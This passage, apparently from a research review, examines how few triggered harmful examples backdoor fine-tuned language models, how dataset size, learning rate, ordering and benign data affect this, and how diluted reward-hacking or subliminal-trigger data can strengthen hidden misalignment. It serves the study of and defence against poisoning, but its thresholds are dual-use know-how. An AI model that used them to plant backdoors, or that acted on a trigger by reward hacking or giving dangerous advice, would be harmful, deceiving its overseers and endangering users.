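The team summarised the Llama results with a formula, where *n* is the dataset size and *β* is the number of triggered examples:

$$\text{success} = 0.86 \times n^{-0.86^{\beta}}$$

Each additional triggered example multiplies the exponent by 0.86. The exponent therefore shrinks towards zero as the count rises, and the dataset size matters less and less. The formula gives these success rates:

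| Triggered examples | *n* = 1,000 | *n* = 10,000 | *n* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 19% | 11% | 7% |
| 20 | 61% | 55% | 49% |
| 30 | 80% | 78% | 76% |
| 50 | 86% | 86% | 85% |

Increasing the dataset size a hundredfold lowers the attack's success rate by about 12 percentage points with 20 triggered examples, but by only about four with 30. Benign data help a little, and in relative terms they help most when there are too few harmful examples for the attack to work reliably, as with 10 examples, where they cut the success rate by more than half.

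The formula can also be turned round to give the number of triggered examples needed for a success rate *A*:

$$\beta = \frac{\ln\left(\ln n \,/\, \ln(0.86/A)\right)}{\ln(1/0.86)}$$

An attack needs about 17 harmful examples in a dataset of 1,000 to reach a 50% success rate, about 19 in 10,000 and about 20 in 100,000. These are shares of 1.7%, 0.19% and 0.02%. A provider who considered a share of 0.02% negligible would miss an attack that succeeds half the time.

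These figures are only as reliable as the formula, which the team found by symbolic regression. In this method, a program tries many combinations of basic operations to find a simple equation that fits the data. The team warns that many functions behave alike within the range they tested, and that small changes to the data or the permitted operations can lead to a different equation. The formula's maximum is also 86%, although the model in the example above reached 96%. The formula is a reasonable summary of how weakly success depended on dataset size, but not a basis for predicting what would happen with 10 million examples.

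### GPT-3.5 Turbo and a change of language

Souly, Rando and colleagues repeated the experiment with GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The amount of benign data again made little difference. GPT-3.5 needed more harmful examples than Llama to reach a high success rate, but the team couldn't tell why, since OpenAI doesn't publish how the service trains its models. The service may use LoRA or a different learning rate, and the models may also differ in size.

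They also tried a version with a harmless behaviour in place of compliance, where the model learned to answer English questions in German when the trigger was present. The clean data were general-knowledge questions with English answers. For each altered example, they added the trigger to the question and replaced the answer with GPT-3.5's own German translation of it. Checking for German is easier than judging harm, and the result depends less on how capable the model is.

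At all three dataset sizes, the success rate passed 80% between 50 and 90 altered examples. Those examples made up 5% to 9% of the smallest dataset and 0.05% to 0.09% of the largest. The evidence is weaker for the largest dataset because training on 100,000 examples was expensive, so the team ran most of those settings only once.

They fitted a formula to these results too, success = (2/*n*)^(0.9^*β*). It agrees with the main finding that dataset size matters little, but its thresholds look too low. As printed, it passes 80% at about 32 harmful examples for the smallest dataset and 37 for the largest, while they report a range of 50 to 90.

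Triggered broad misalignment seems about as hard to dilute. In *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment* (2026), a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model gave misaligned answers to 22.8% of triggered prompts after training without benign data, and to 18.5% after training with the highest proportion of benign data. These results are for proportions rather than counts, so they are weaker evidence that the count is what matters.

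### Learning rate and order

The learning rate affected the threshold much more than the dataset size did. In the language experiment, with datasets of 1,000 examples, lowering the learning-rate multiplier in OpenAI's service from 16 to 1 raised the number of altered examples needed for 80% success from 20 to 90. Llama also needed more triggered examples at lower learning rates.

Changing the learning rate therefore changed the required number of harmful examples by a factor of 4.5. By the fitted curve for Llama, making the dataset 100 times as large changes that number by a factor of only about 1.2. These figures come from different models and behaviours, but the difference is large enough that a provider shouldn't set a limit on the number of harmful examples without also considering the learning rate. "Near-constant" in the paper's title means that the number stays nearly the same across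 dataset sizes when the other settings are unchanged.

Adding benign data also spreads the harmful examples over more batches. If 30 triggered examples are in a shuffled dataset of 1,000, some share a batch, and only about 20 of the 31 updates include any. In a dataset of 100,000, nearly every one is in a different batch. This could matter because, in a related pretraining experiment, models needed more poisoned examples when many of them shared a batch. The team suspects that a model needs a certain number of separate updates to learn the behaviour. If so, spreading out the harmful examples could offset some of the dilution. The effect is probably small here, however, because the team saw it clearly only in batches with far more poisoned examples.

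In the experiments described so far, the team shuffled the triggered examples among the benign ones. They also tried putting all the triggered examples, together with the matching refusals, at either the beginning or the end of Llama's training. Spreading them throughout the dataset was the most effective overall.

When the triggered examples came last, 100 or more of them worked about as well as the same number spread throughout, but 20 were not enough. Fewer triggered examples were enough when the dataset had 1,000 examples than when it had 10,000. The benign training that came first apparently made the behaviour harder to learn, and the team has no good explanation for this. If the learning rate declined during training, triggered examples at the end had much less effect because the last updates were very small.

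The paper is inconsistent about whether triggered examples work when they come at the beginning of training. The text describes 20 as enough, but the captions describe this order as mostly ineffective. Either way, the team found that the behaviour faded after enough further benign training.

### Mixing and later retraining

In the runs that began with the triggered examples, Llama then trained only on ordinary instructions. After 100,000 of them, the success rate was close to zero, regardless of how many triggered examples the model had started with. At a batch size of 32, this is about 3,100 updates. (The caption gives 32,000 steps, probably by mistake.)

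The same amount of benign data had barely weakened the behaviour when the team mixed it with the triggered examples. The results differ because later retraining gives the model many more updates after its last triggered example. In a shuffled dataset, *β* triggered examples divide the benign data into *β* + 1 stretches of the same average length. With 30 triggered examples in a dataset of 100,000, each stretch contains about 3,200 benign examples on average, or roughly 100 updates. The model therefore trains on a triggered example about every 100 updates, and only about 100 updates follow the last one. With later retraining, all 3,100 benign updates come after the last triggered example.

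Mixing lowers the share of harmful examples, but the model keeps seeing them until near the end of training, whereas retraining gives it a long period to forget them. Both procedures can produce a dataset that is 99.98% benign, so a provider can infer little from that figure about how safe the model will be.

A steady rate of forgetting doesn't fully explain the difference, as a simple calculation suggests. Suppose that 100,000 later benign examples reduce the effect of a triggered example to a tenth. If the triggered examples are instead spread evenly through those 100,000, they keep about 39% of their effect on average:

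$$\int_0^1 0.1^{x}\,dx = \frac{1-0.1}{\ln 10} \approx 0.39$$

The dataset would then need about 2.6 times as many triggered examples to have the same effect as without forgetting. But in the fitted curve, the number needed rises by a factor of only about 1.2 between 1,000 and 100,000 examples. Perhaps forgetting is slow at first, or a model retains a behaviour better when the examples of it are spaced out. There is a hint of the second explanation in the pretraining experiments, where how the team mixed poisoned and clean batches affected how quickly the behaviour faded under later clean training. However, they compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule.

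The choice of benign data may also have contributed. The team tested Llama on 100 questions that sound dangerous but are harmless. The original model refused 6% of them, and a model fine-tuned on 1,000 examples, none of them triggered, refused 29%. If these ordinary instructions make Llama more likely to refuse, they could also help remove triggered compliance. Fine-tuning on Alpaca weakened refusals in the 2023 experiments, so 100,000 examples like Alpaca's might not have the same effect.

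Retraining works much faster when the new data directly contradict the unwanted behaviour. Souly, Rando and colleagues took two GPT-3.5 models that had learned to switch to German, one from 90 altered examples and the other from 180, each in a dataset of 10,000. They trained both to answer German questions in English, as a stand-in for safety training. Between 50 and 100 of these new examples substantially reduced the success rate, and at least 100 brought it below 30%, though not to zero. A defender can write such examples without knowing the trigger, but must know which behaviour to look for.

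Safety training may not work as well against other backdoors. The team notes that in 2024 Hubinger and colleagues planted backdoors in Claude models that survived standard safety training, particularly in larger models. The backdoors in GPT-3.5 came from fine-tuning, which may have changed only a few weights and so been easier to reverse.

Retraining a model on benign data after harmful fine-tuning also seems to reduce broad misalignment more than mixing benign data in with the harmful examples. Wang and colleagues at OpenAI nearly eliminated broad misalignment by retraining on 120 examples of secure code.

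*Conditional misalignment* tested both procedures on GPT-4o with the same insecure code and ordinary conversations. Retraining, like mixing, left the model looking aligned on standard questions, but the two gave very different results under the coding prompt:

| Training data | Misaligned answers under the coding prompt |
|---|---|
| 90% insecure code, 10% conversations, mixed | 25.0% |
| 20% insecure code, 80% conversations, mixed | 22.3% |
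| Insecure code, followed by 10,000 conversations | 0.41% |

Changing the mixture from mostly insecure to mostly benign reduced misalignment by less than three points. Retraining nearly eliminated it, although the original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers under the same prompt. The mixtures varied the share of insecure code instead of adding benign data to a fixed amount of it, so these results are better evidence about the effect of training order than about the effect of the number of harmful examples.

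### Tests without a trigger

A triggered behaviour differs from a general loss of refusals. Llama learned to comply in one narrow situation and to keep refusing in all others, from training data that demonstrated both. Harmful examples that a customer collects by accident contain no trigger and probably come without an equal number of refusals. They teach the model to comply with harmful requests in general.

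Benign data might dilute training with a trigger and training without one to different degrees. The ordinary instructions in the Llama datasets never contained the trigger, so they didn't directly teach the model how to respond to it, which may be why mixing them in had so little effect. Without a trigger, the harmful and benign examples look more alike, and training on one is more likely to affect what the model learned from the other. That could preserve refusals or, as with Alpaca, weaken them further. The experiments with triggers can't show which is more likely.

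Tests that add benign data to a fixed number of harmful examples that have no trigger are rare. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran one of the closest in *Safety Offset Learning*. They fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 1,000 examples that have benign content but weaken the model's refusals. They then added up to 2,000 ordinary examples from either SAMSum, a collection of chat conversations with summaries, or GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

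Each model was tested on 520 harmful requests. An attack counted as successful if the answer contained no refusal phrase. A language model also scored the answers for harmfulness from 1 to 5.

| Ordinary examples added | Success, SAMSum | Harmfulness, SAMSum | Success, GSM8K | Harmfulness, GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 94% | 2.47 | 94% | 2.47 |
| 500 | 79% | 1.76 | 86% | 2.04 |
| 1,000 | 86% | 1.86 | 81% | 1.78 |
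| 1,500 | 95% | 2.43 | 95% | 2.00 |
| 2,000 | 96% | 1.90 | 56% | 1.53 |

Models trained on 1,000 ordinary examples alone had success rates of 2% and 3%, with harmfulness scores of about 1.05. Even the most diluted datasets therefore left the model much less safe than ordinary fine-tuning did.

The benefit didn't increase steadily with the amount of benign data. With SAMSum, 500 added examples seemed to help more than 2,000, though chance may account for much of this unevenness. The harmfulness score fell in every mixture, sometimes substantially, while the success rate often stayed about the same. The benign data may therefore have made the answers less harmful without restoring refusals.

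Harmfulness could also have dropped partly because the model was trained on the refusal-weakening examples fewer times, not only because their share was lower. The undiluted scores match those of a run with 1,000 updates in batches of four, which gives 4,000 exposures to these examples. If the mixed runs were equally long, adding 2,000 ordinary examples reduced the exposures to about 1,333.

In another test, Jesson Wang and colleagues kept the dataset at 1,000 examples and varied the share of refusal-weakening ones. The success rate rose from 11% at a 10% share to 94% at 100%, with most of the increase above a 70% share. If the rate never fell as the share grew, it was at most about 50% at a share of one third. The mixtures with 2,000 added examples had the same one-third share but contained 1,000 refusal-weakening examples instead of about 333, and their success rates were 56% and 96%. The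 share alone therefore doesn't seem to determine the damage, although the two experiments may differ in other ways.

These results are limited evidence about the effect of a few harmful examples in a customer's file. The 1,000 examples were not harmful in content, and they far outnumbered the 20 or 50 that matter for the Llama result. The most diluted dataset was also only three times as large as the original, whereas Souly, Rando and colleagues covered a hundredfold range.

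In *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates* (2026), an internal measure of harmful training varied with the share of untriggered harmful examples even when their number stayed the same. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) found that adding benign data to a fixed number of poisoned examples can strengthen their effect. A more direct test would take 20 or 50 untriggered harmful examples, leave out the matching refusals, and measure lost refusals as the benign data grow from 1,000 to 100,000 examples. Published results from such a test are hard to find.

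## Why count matters in some experiments and share in others

In the experiments by Souly, Rando and colleagues, the number of harmful examples mattered far more than their share of the data. But when Ziqun Bao and colleagues varied the two separately in *Harmful SFT Leaves a Continuous Trace in LLM Checkpoint Updates*, the share was the better predictor.

### Measuring harmful training from the weights

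Bao and colleagues fine-tuned four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on datasets of 50, 100 or 200 examples. At each size they tried harmful shares from 0% to 100%, with five runs per setting. The harmful examples had no trigger, and the benign ones were conversations, school mathematics and programming tasks. Every run lasted 100 updates, each on a batch of 16 examples, whatever the size of the dataset.

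The outcome in this experiment was a number computed from the weights, without asking the model anything. To get it, the team first trained three sets of reference models from the same starting point. One set learned only to comply with harmful requests, another only to refuse them, and the last only to do ordinary tasks. Subtracting the original weights from the trained ones gives each model's update. The team averaged the updates within each set, then averaged the refusal and ordinary-task results into a single non-harmful reference. They approximated the update of each new model as a mixture of the two references:

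$$\Delta W \approx \gamma_C\,\mu_C + \gamma_N\,\mu_N, \qquad s_H = \frac{\gamma_C}{\gamma_C+\gamma_N}$$

Here μ_C is the average harmful update, μ_N is the non-harmful reference, and the two coefficients can't be negative. *s_H* is 1 when a model's update looks entirely harmful and 0 when it looks entirely harmless. The team also built an audit tool, TRACE, on this measure.

With the share held fixed, a fourfold change in dataset size altered *s_H* by less than 0.02 on average. Raising the share while keeping the count fixed always increased *s_H*. Across the four models, share alone accounted for 92% to 97% of the variation in *s_H*, and count alone for 61% to 76%. Together they accounted for 95% to 98%, so the number of distinct examples may also matter a little.

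A change in the weights matters here only if behaviour changes with it. To check, Bao and colleagues ran four automated jailbreak methods on 300 fine-tuned models. The rank correlation between *s_H* and attack success was 0.93 for Llama, 0.89 for Qwen, 0.85 for OLMo and 0.72 for Mistral. But each model had trained on only one kind of data, so much of the correlation comes from the obvious difference between harmful and harmless training. After the team controlled for the kind of data and the length of training, the correlations fell to 0.52, 0.31, 0.30 and -0.18 respectively.

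Larger runs on mixed data give better support for the measure. The team trained Llama and Qwen for one epoch on 10,000 varied examples, with harmful shares between 0% and 10%, and *s_H* and attack success correlated at about 0.9. At a 1% share, or 100 harmful examples, Llama's attack success rate was 38 percentage points higher than when the same 100 requests were answered with refusals. For Qwen the gap was about 12 points. The measure does seem to track behaviour, though less closely than the headline correlations suggest.

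### Exposures could explain both results

Bao and colleagues conclude that share matters more than "cumulative harmful exposure", but their test compared share with the number of distinct harmful examples. It didn't compare share with the number of times training processed them. A run of 100 updates in batches of 16 processes 1,600 examples, including repeats. Harmful exposures are therefore 1,600 times the harmful share, at every dataset size:

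| Dataset size | Harmful share | Harmful count | Epochs | Harmful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10% | 5 | 32 | 160 |
| 100 | 10% | 10 | 16 | 160 |
| 200 | 10% | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| 100 | 20% | 20 | 16 | 320 |
| 50 | 40% | 20 | 32 | 640 |

The first three rows have the same share and the same exposures. The last three have the same count, and their exposures rise with the share. In this experiment, anything that depends on exposures would look as if it depended on share.

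In the single-epoch runs by Souly, Rando and colleagues, the model saw each example once, so exposures equalled the count and the same dependence on exposures would look like a dependence on count. Neither paper makes this connection, which is inferred from their training settings. The experiments also differ in their models, data and what they measured.

Two other results also suggest that the number of exposures matters. *Thought-Transfer* found that attacks succeeded more often when training lasted more epochs, which raises exposures without changing share or count. In the 10,000-example runs by Bao and colleagues, attack success at a 5% share generally rose during training, as exposures grew from about 100 to 500. Neither result is decisive, because the same pattern would appear if the share determined the level of harm and the model needed time to reach it.

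A better test would measure refusals after training on untriggered harmful examples in four kinds of run:

| Run | Dataset size | Harmful count | Epochs | Harmful share | Harmful exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 | 100 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| B | 10,000 | 100 | 1 | 1% | 100 |
| C | 1,000 | 25 | 4 | 2.5% | 100 |
| D | 10,000 | 100 | 4 | 1% | 400 |

If the number of exposures determines the damage, A, B and C should be alike and D should be worse. If count determines it, A, B and D should be alike and C should be milder. If share determines it, A should be worst, followed by C, then B and D equally. Each run would also need its own benign-only control.

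The measure *s_H* wouldn't be suitable for this test because it is a ratio. Doubling both coefficients leaves it unchanged, so it depends only on the direction of the update, not its length. Training a model four times as long on the same mixture could leave *s_H* the same and still make the model refuse far less often.

### A toy model of refusals

A simple model helps to show when benign data should matter. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a fit to any experiment. Suppose that the log-odds of refusing a harmful request start at *z*₀, fall by *a* with each harmful exposure and change by *r* with each benign one:

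$$z = z_0 - aH + rB, \qquad P(\text{refusal}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

*H* and *B* are the numbers of harmful and benign exposures. With *z*₀ = 6, the model refuses 99.8% of harmful requests at the start. With *a* = 0.2, the number of harmful exposures that brings refusals down to 50% is (6 + *rB*)/0.2:

| Effect of one benign exposure | *B* = 1,000 | *B* = 10,000 | *B* = 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
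| Neutral (*r* = 0) | 30 | 30 | 30 |
| Protective (*r* = 0.001) | 35 | 80 | 530 |
| Damaging (*r* = -0.0005) | 28 | 5 | 0 |

If benign data is neutral, 30 harmful exposures are enough no matter how much benign data the customer adds. If it is protective, adding more counteracts the harmful data, although it takes 10,000 benign exposures to offset 50 harmful ones. If it is damaging, adding more lowers refusals further, and 12,000 benign exposures would bring them down to 50% without any harmful data.

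The same formula can make either share or count look decisive. For example, with neutral benign data and a single epoch, *H* is the harmful count, which is the formula's only input. In a run of 1,600 exposures on the same kind of data, *H* is 1,600 times the share, so refusals reach 50% at a share of 1.9%, regardless of dataset size.

A limit on the harmful share makes most sense when benign data is protective. With *r* = 0.001, one harmful exposure cancels 200 benign ones, so a harmful share of about 0.5% leaves refusals unchanged. Below that share refusals get stronger, and above it longer training does more damage. With neutral data no harmful share is safe, because the damage from even a tiny share adds up if training continues.

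The results for triggered compliance suggest a very small *r*. On the curve Souly, Rando and colleagues fitted for Llama, adding 99,000 ordinary examples to a dataset of 1,000 raises the number of triggered examples needed for 50% success by about 3.4. One triggered example therefore offsets about 29,000 ordinary ones.

The toy model also fails here. At that rate, 100,000 benign examples should cancel only three or four triggered ones, yet that many almost completely removed the behaviour when they came after all the triggered examples. The formula only adds up exposures, so it can't account for their order.

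### Gradients of benign and harmful data

Researchers can estimate the sign of *r* from gradients. The gradient of a batch is the direction in weight space that increases its loss fastest, and training moves the weights the opposite way. Let *g*_user be the gradient of the customer's data, and *g*_safe the gradient of a safety loss, which is low when the model gives safe answers to harmful requests. A small step with learning rate η changes the safety loss by about

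$$-\eta\; g_{\text{user}} \cdot g_{\text{safe}}$$

Training on the customer's data also makes the model safer if the two gradients point in similar directions, and less safe if they point in opposite directions. If they are at right angles, the training step has no effect on safety, to a first approximation.

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Gradient Surgery for Safe LLM Fine-Tuning*, measured the cosine of the angle between the two gradients as the harmful share rose:

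| Harmful share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine | 0.02 | -0.05 | -0.09 | -0.13 | -0.16 |

A cosine of 0.02 is an angle of about 89 degrees, so benign data moved the weights almost perpendicular to the direction that would restore or remove safety. This corresponds to an *r* close to zero. It also explains why a large amount of benign data can fail to cancel a little harmful data. The harmful updates move the model away from refusing, and the benign updates mostly don't move it back.

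The cosines are only a rough guide to how much harm a given share does, though. Yi and colleagues found that a model trained with 5% harmful data gave unsafe answers to 34.9% of test prompts, and one trained with 10% did so for 51.0%. A straight line between the first two cosines crosses zero at a share of about 7%, which would have suggested that 5% was harmless. A cosine doesn't measure the length of the gradients. A safety-trained model assigns low probability to harmful answers, so they probably produce larger gradients than film reviews that the model can already classify, and over many steps they could do more damage than the cosine suggests.

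Refusal examples reinforce one another during fine-tuning, unlike other harmless data such as cooking tips and film reviews, whose gradients point in unrelated directions. In *Safety at One Shot* (2026), the gradients of different refusals pointed in nearly the same few directions, and the gradient of a single general refusal closely approximated that of a whole batch.

### When benign data does damage

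Fine-tuning on benign data alone sometimes destroys refusals, so a near-zero cosine can't be the whole explanation. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) raised attack success from near 0% to as much as 85.7% by fine-tuning on 100 benign examples. The toy model would need a strongly negative *r* to produce this result.

Conflicting gradients are one possible cause. In *Follow the Gradient*, Reddy, Abbas and colleagues (2026) describe a 2024 experiment in which He and colleagues chose 100 benign examples whose gradients resembled those of harmful ones. Fine-tuning on them raised attack success above 70%, compared with 13% for 100 random examples. Reddy and colleagues applied a similar idea to a public dataset of 939,343 examples. Removing the 20% whose gradients were most similar to those of unsafe answers lowered the success of jailbreak attacks on the trained models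 by up to 22%. A dataset's average effect can therefore hide the fact that some benign examples make a model safer while others make it less safe.

But Guo and colleagues found that safety broke to a comparable degree whether examples were selected for high conflict, selected for low conflict, or not selected. Conflict can cause the damage, but it isn't necessary. The difference from the 2024 result may come from the models. In their main analysis, they did the safety training themselves, and the refusals it produced may have been easier to remove than those in a company's released model.

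Their own explanation is that safety training mostly changes what the model does with a harmful request, not whether it recognises one. They measured how strongly each layer favoured words that begin a refusal and words that begin a compliant answer. After fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples, the refusal signal still grew through the layers, but the compliance signal rose earlier and ended higher. The margin between the two signals works much like the log-odds in the toy model, and benign data can reduce it just by making compliance more likely in general.

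The change was concentrated near the output. Guo and colleagues measured sharpness, which is how strongly the probability of a target answer responds to small changes in the weights. In one component of the last layer, sharpness rose 11.2-fold for refusals but only 1.2-fold for science questions. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 10%, while refusals collapsed. A few safety examples restored the refusals. Starting the answer with a fixed refusal phrase could also cut attack success by 50% without changing the weights, so the model could still recognise harmful requests.

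The damage from benign examples may also speed up during training. *The Geometry of Alignment Collapse* (2026) argues on theoretical grounds that, early in fine-tuning, the loss of safety grows at least as fast as the fourth power of training time. At exactly that rate, doubling the training time would make the loss of safety 16 times as large. A constant *r* would then be wrong even for a single kind of data, because the first benign examples would seem harmless and later ones would not. *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring* (2026) also treats the damage as cumulative, and tracks how far the weights drift in dangerous directions during benign fine-tuning.

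It is unclear whether safety has directions of its own. *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct* (2025) found that the directions with the strongest effect on behaviour amplified both usefulness and harmfulness. Refusal gradients could still lie in a few directions if useful skills depend on the same ones. But the finding makes it less likely that any large dataset is exactly neutral, and a provider can't assume that *r* is zero just because the examples look harmless.

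### Image generators trained from scratch

The clearest evidence that share matters comes from a different kind of model, a text-to-image generator. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same generator from scratch on datasets that differed in size and in their share of unsafe images, such as those showing violence or nudity. Each run lasted 100,000 updates in batches of 256. The researchers gave every model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of them meant to elicit unsafe images, and used a classifier to judge the outputs.

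| Training images | Unsafe share | Distinct unsafe images | Unsafe exposures | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About 8 million | 0% | 0 | 0 | 16.6% |
| About 8 million | 1.2% | 96,000 | 0.31 million | 20.6% |
| 1 million | 1.2% | 12,100 | 0.31 million | 21.5% |
| 100,000 | 1.2% | 1,200 | 0.31 million | 23.5% |
| 1 million | 9.6% | 96,000 | 2.5 million | 26.2% |
| 8.6 million | 9.6% | 96,000, many repeated | 2.5 million | 26.4% |

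Count isn't decisive here. The same 96,000 unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs at a 1.2% share and 26.2% at a 9.6% share. Between 1 million and 8 million images, dataset size made no significant difference at a given share. The smallest dataset did worse, which Friedrich and colleagues attribute to its lack of variety.

When the number of updates is fixed, however, exposures to unsafe examples rise with their share, as they did in the experiments by Bao's team. Friedrich and colleagues recognised this and added a run with a 0.6% share that lasted twice as long. Between 100,000 and 200,000 updates, the run's unsafe exposures doubled, but its rate of unsafe outputs rose only from 18.4% to 18.8%. Doubling the share instead, while keeping to 100,000 updates, raised the rate by 1.6 percentage points.

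This is evidence against the number of exposures as a universal explanation, but it rests on a small difference. After 200,000 updates, the model with a 0.6% share had about as many unsafe exposures as the one with a 1.2% share had after 100,000. Their rates were 18.8% and 20.0%, respectively, on a sample of 4,000 prompts, each with a standard error of about 0.6 points. The longer run also used only one random seed. The stronger evidence is that the rate stayed between 18.0% and 18.9% at every later checkpoint.

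### Copying a distribution and overturning a refusal

Friedrich and colleagues explain the role of share by the training objective, which rewards a model for matching its data. Suppose that a fraction *p* of the training answers to some kind of prompt are unsafe, and that the model gives an unsafe answer with probability *q*. Its average loss is

$$L(q) = -p\log q-(1-p)\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at *q* = *p*. At that point, unsafe examples push *q* up exactly as much as safe ones push it down, so more training on the same mixture doesn't change *q*. The number of exposures affects how quickly *q* reaches the value set by the share of unsafe examples.

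In this argument, the relevant share is the proportion of harmful answers among all answers to the same kind of prompt. If a dataset has 30 harmful examples and 100,000 benign ones on other subjects, the harmful examples make up 0.03% of the dataset but 100% of the answers to harmful requests. Full compliance with such requests is then optimal under the training objective, and the benign data doesn't counteract this. The model almost always refuses at the start, and training ends long before it could reach that optimum, so how far it moves towards compliance would depend mainly on the number of exposures to harmful examples.

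The two cases also differ in what the model has to learn. An image generator trained from scratch starts out unable to draw anything, and unsafe training images had the strongest effect on nudity and sexual content, which require specific visual knowledge. A safety-trained chat model can often already produce the harmful answer, so a few examples only have to shift it from refusing to complying.

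This account doesn't explain all of the image results. A 1.2% share of unsafe images led to 20.6% unsafe outputs, a much higher rate than in the dataset, partly because most of the test prompts asked for unsafe content. And if captions perfectly separated unsafe images from safe ones, adding safe images shouldn't have diluted the effect either. Perhaps many captions were ambiguous enough for safe images to compete with unsafe ones.

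Friedrich and colleagues then fine-tuned each model on about 3,000 attractive images that all four of their safety classifiers labelled safe, and the rate of unsafe outputs rose for every model. The rate rose from 16.6% to 25.3% for the model that had never trained on an image labelled unsafe. The researchers suggest that this fine-tuning made the generated images more realistic, and that a more capable generator also produces more convincing unsafe images.

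## Experiments that change the kind of benign data

Most of the experiments described so far changed how much benign data surrounded the harmful examples. In *Homeopathic Learning* (November 2026), Matt Clarke, Jan Dubiński and colleagues also changed the kind of benign data. They found that a model may learn almost nothing from a set of bad examples alone, yet pick up a hidden behaviour when similar benign examples dilute them. The name comes from homeopathy, a pseudoscience whose followers believe that diluting a remedy makes it stronger.

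### Reward hacking under a special prompt

A model is reward hacking when it satisfies the letter of a scoring rule but ignores its purpose. In one training example, the user asks for a definition and says the score depends on the proportion of technical keywords, and the answer is little more than a list of keywords. Fine-tuning on such answers can cause broad misalignment. To prevent this, some developers use inoculation prompting, which means adding a system prompt that asks for the bad behaviour during training. They hope the model will then behave normally when no prompt asks for it.

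Clarke and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B for five epochs on 970 examples. Each reward-hacking example came with an inoculation prompt. The clean examples were other tasks from the same collection, paired with the original model's own answers and an ordinary assistant prompt. The team then asked the fine-tuned model 56 unrelated questions under each prompt, and a language model judged the answers.

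After training on reward hacking alone, the model gave misaligned answers 6.7% of the time under the inoculation prompt, compared with 4.3% before fine-tuning. When reward hacking made up only 20% of the data, the rate was 15.7%. In one answer, the model told a user whose question was about a four-year-old who might have swallowed a button battery that there was no need to call anyone. Under the ordinary prompt, the rate was 4.5%, so a standard safety test would have shown nothing unusual.

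The 20% dataset contained 194 reward-hacking examples instead of 970. Counting repeats, the model processed 970 such examples instead of 4,850, over the same number of updates. The share, count and exposures all fell by 80%, yet misalignment under the inoculation prompt more than doubled. The team reports each run at its worst epoch, which inflates the rates a little. A model trained only on clean examples reached 5.4% by this method, so the inflation is far too small to explain the increase.

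The effect depended on what the other 80% of the data contained:

| Data mixed with the reward-hacking examples | Misaligned answers under the inoculation prompt |
|---|---|
| Similar tasks, answered by the original model | 15.7% |
| Alpaca (general instructions) | 9.7% |
| CodeAlpaca (programming instructions) | 8.8% |
| Open-Platypus (science and logic questions) | 7.6% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 6.0% |
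| None (reward hacking only) | 6.7% |

Similar tasks had by far the strongest effect. The differences among the other datasets are small, and chance may account for some of them. Each of the five datasets replaced four fifths of the reward-hacking examples, but none made the model clearly safer under the inoculation prompt.

The model also gave misaligned answers 9.5% of the time under a prompt it had not seen in training, compared with 5.0% for the original model. The prompt was worded similarly to the inoculation prompt but didn't describe reward hacking.

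### Learning German from lists of numbers

The effect was much larger in an experiment with a harmless behaviour, answering in German. The experiment relied on subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's outputs even though those outputs are unrelated to the trait.

Clarke and colleagues told Qwen3-8B to answer only in German and had it continue lists of numbers for a user with a particular first name, which served as the trigger. They kept only answers that were plain lists of numbers, so none contained any German. They then had the same model continue lists for users with other names or no name, this time without the German instruction. The team fine-tuned fresh copies of Qwen3-8B on the trigger lists, either alone or mixed with these clean lists, and asked the copies ordinary questions.

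A copy trained on 5,000 trigger lists alone never answered in German. As the team added clean lists, it answered in German more often when the prompt contained the trigger name, reaching 72.0% with 100,000 clean lists. It still never answered in German when the prompt contained another name or no name.

Adding clean data also lengthens training. To rule out longer training as the cause of the rise, the team trained on the 5,000 trigger lists alone for 8,210 updates, as many as the largest mixture took, and the rate was still 0%. With 100,000 trigger lists and no clean data, the rate never exceeded 4.0%. The team ran these controls only for the most diluted dataset, so longer training could still explain some of the rise at intermediate amounts.

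With the dataset fixed at 30,000 examples, the rate also rose and then fell as the share of trigger lists grew. It was 0% with no trigger lists, peaked at 58.7% when they made up 30% of the data, and returned to 0% when they made up all of it. A second set of runs reached only 36.7% at the 30% share, so the height of the peak is uncertain. A provider that tested a suspicious part of a dataset by training a model on that part alone could wrongly conclude that the data was harmless.

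Clean data couldn't make up for too few trigger lists. With 100,000 clean lists and ten epochs, the results were:

| Trigger lists | Share | Exposures | German answers with the trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 0.4% | 4,000 | 0% |
| 500 | 0.5% | 5,000 | 18.0% |
| 650 | 0.6% | 6,500 | 32.7% |
| 1,500 | 1.5% | 15,000 | 70.0% |
| 5,000 | 4.8% | 50,000 | 72.0% |

The minimum of about 500 is far higher than the 20 or so triggered examples that Souly, Rando and colleagues used to make Llama comply with half of harmful requests. Those examples showed the unwanted behaviour openly, while a list of numbers contains only a faint trace of it.

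The minimum also depends on the batch size, which was 128 in these runs. With 500 trigger lists and batches of 16, 32 or 64, the model never answered in German. The team noticed that the behaviour first appeared when a batch held about one trigger list on average. This can't be a strict rule, because 1,500 trigger lists still worked among 400,000 clean ones, or about one for every two batches. But with only 500, adding clean data eventually diluted the effect as usual. The highest rate in each run averaged 17% with 25,000 clean lists and 1% with 200,000.

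The team trained for one epoch on 50,000 trigger lists and 1 million clean ones, and the model answered in German 84.0% of the time. With ten epochs on a dataset a tenth of that size, the rate was 72.0% in one set of runs and 76.7% in another. The share of trigger lists, the number of exposures to them and the number of updates were practically the same, but the larger dataset had ten times as many distinct trigger lists. In this experiment, then, it made little difference whether the model saw new examples or repeated ones.

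### Other behaviours and an image classifier

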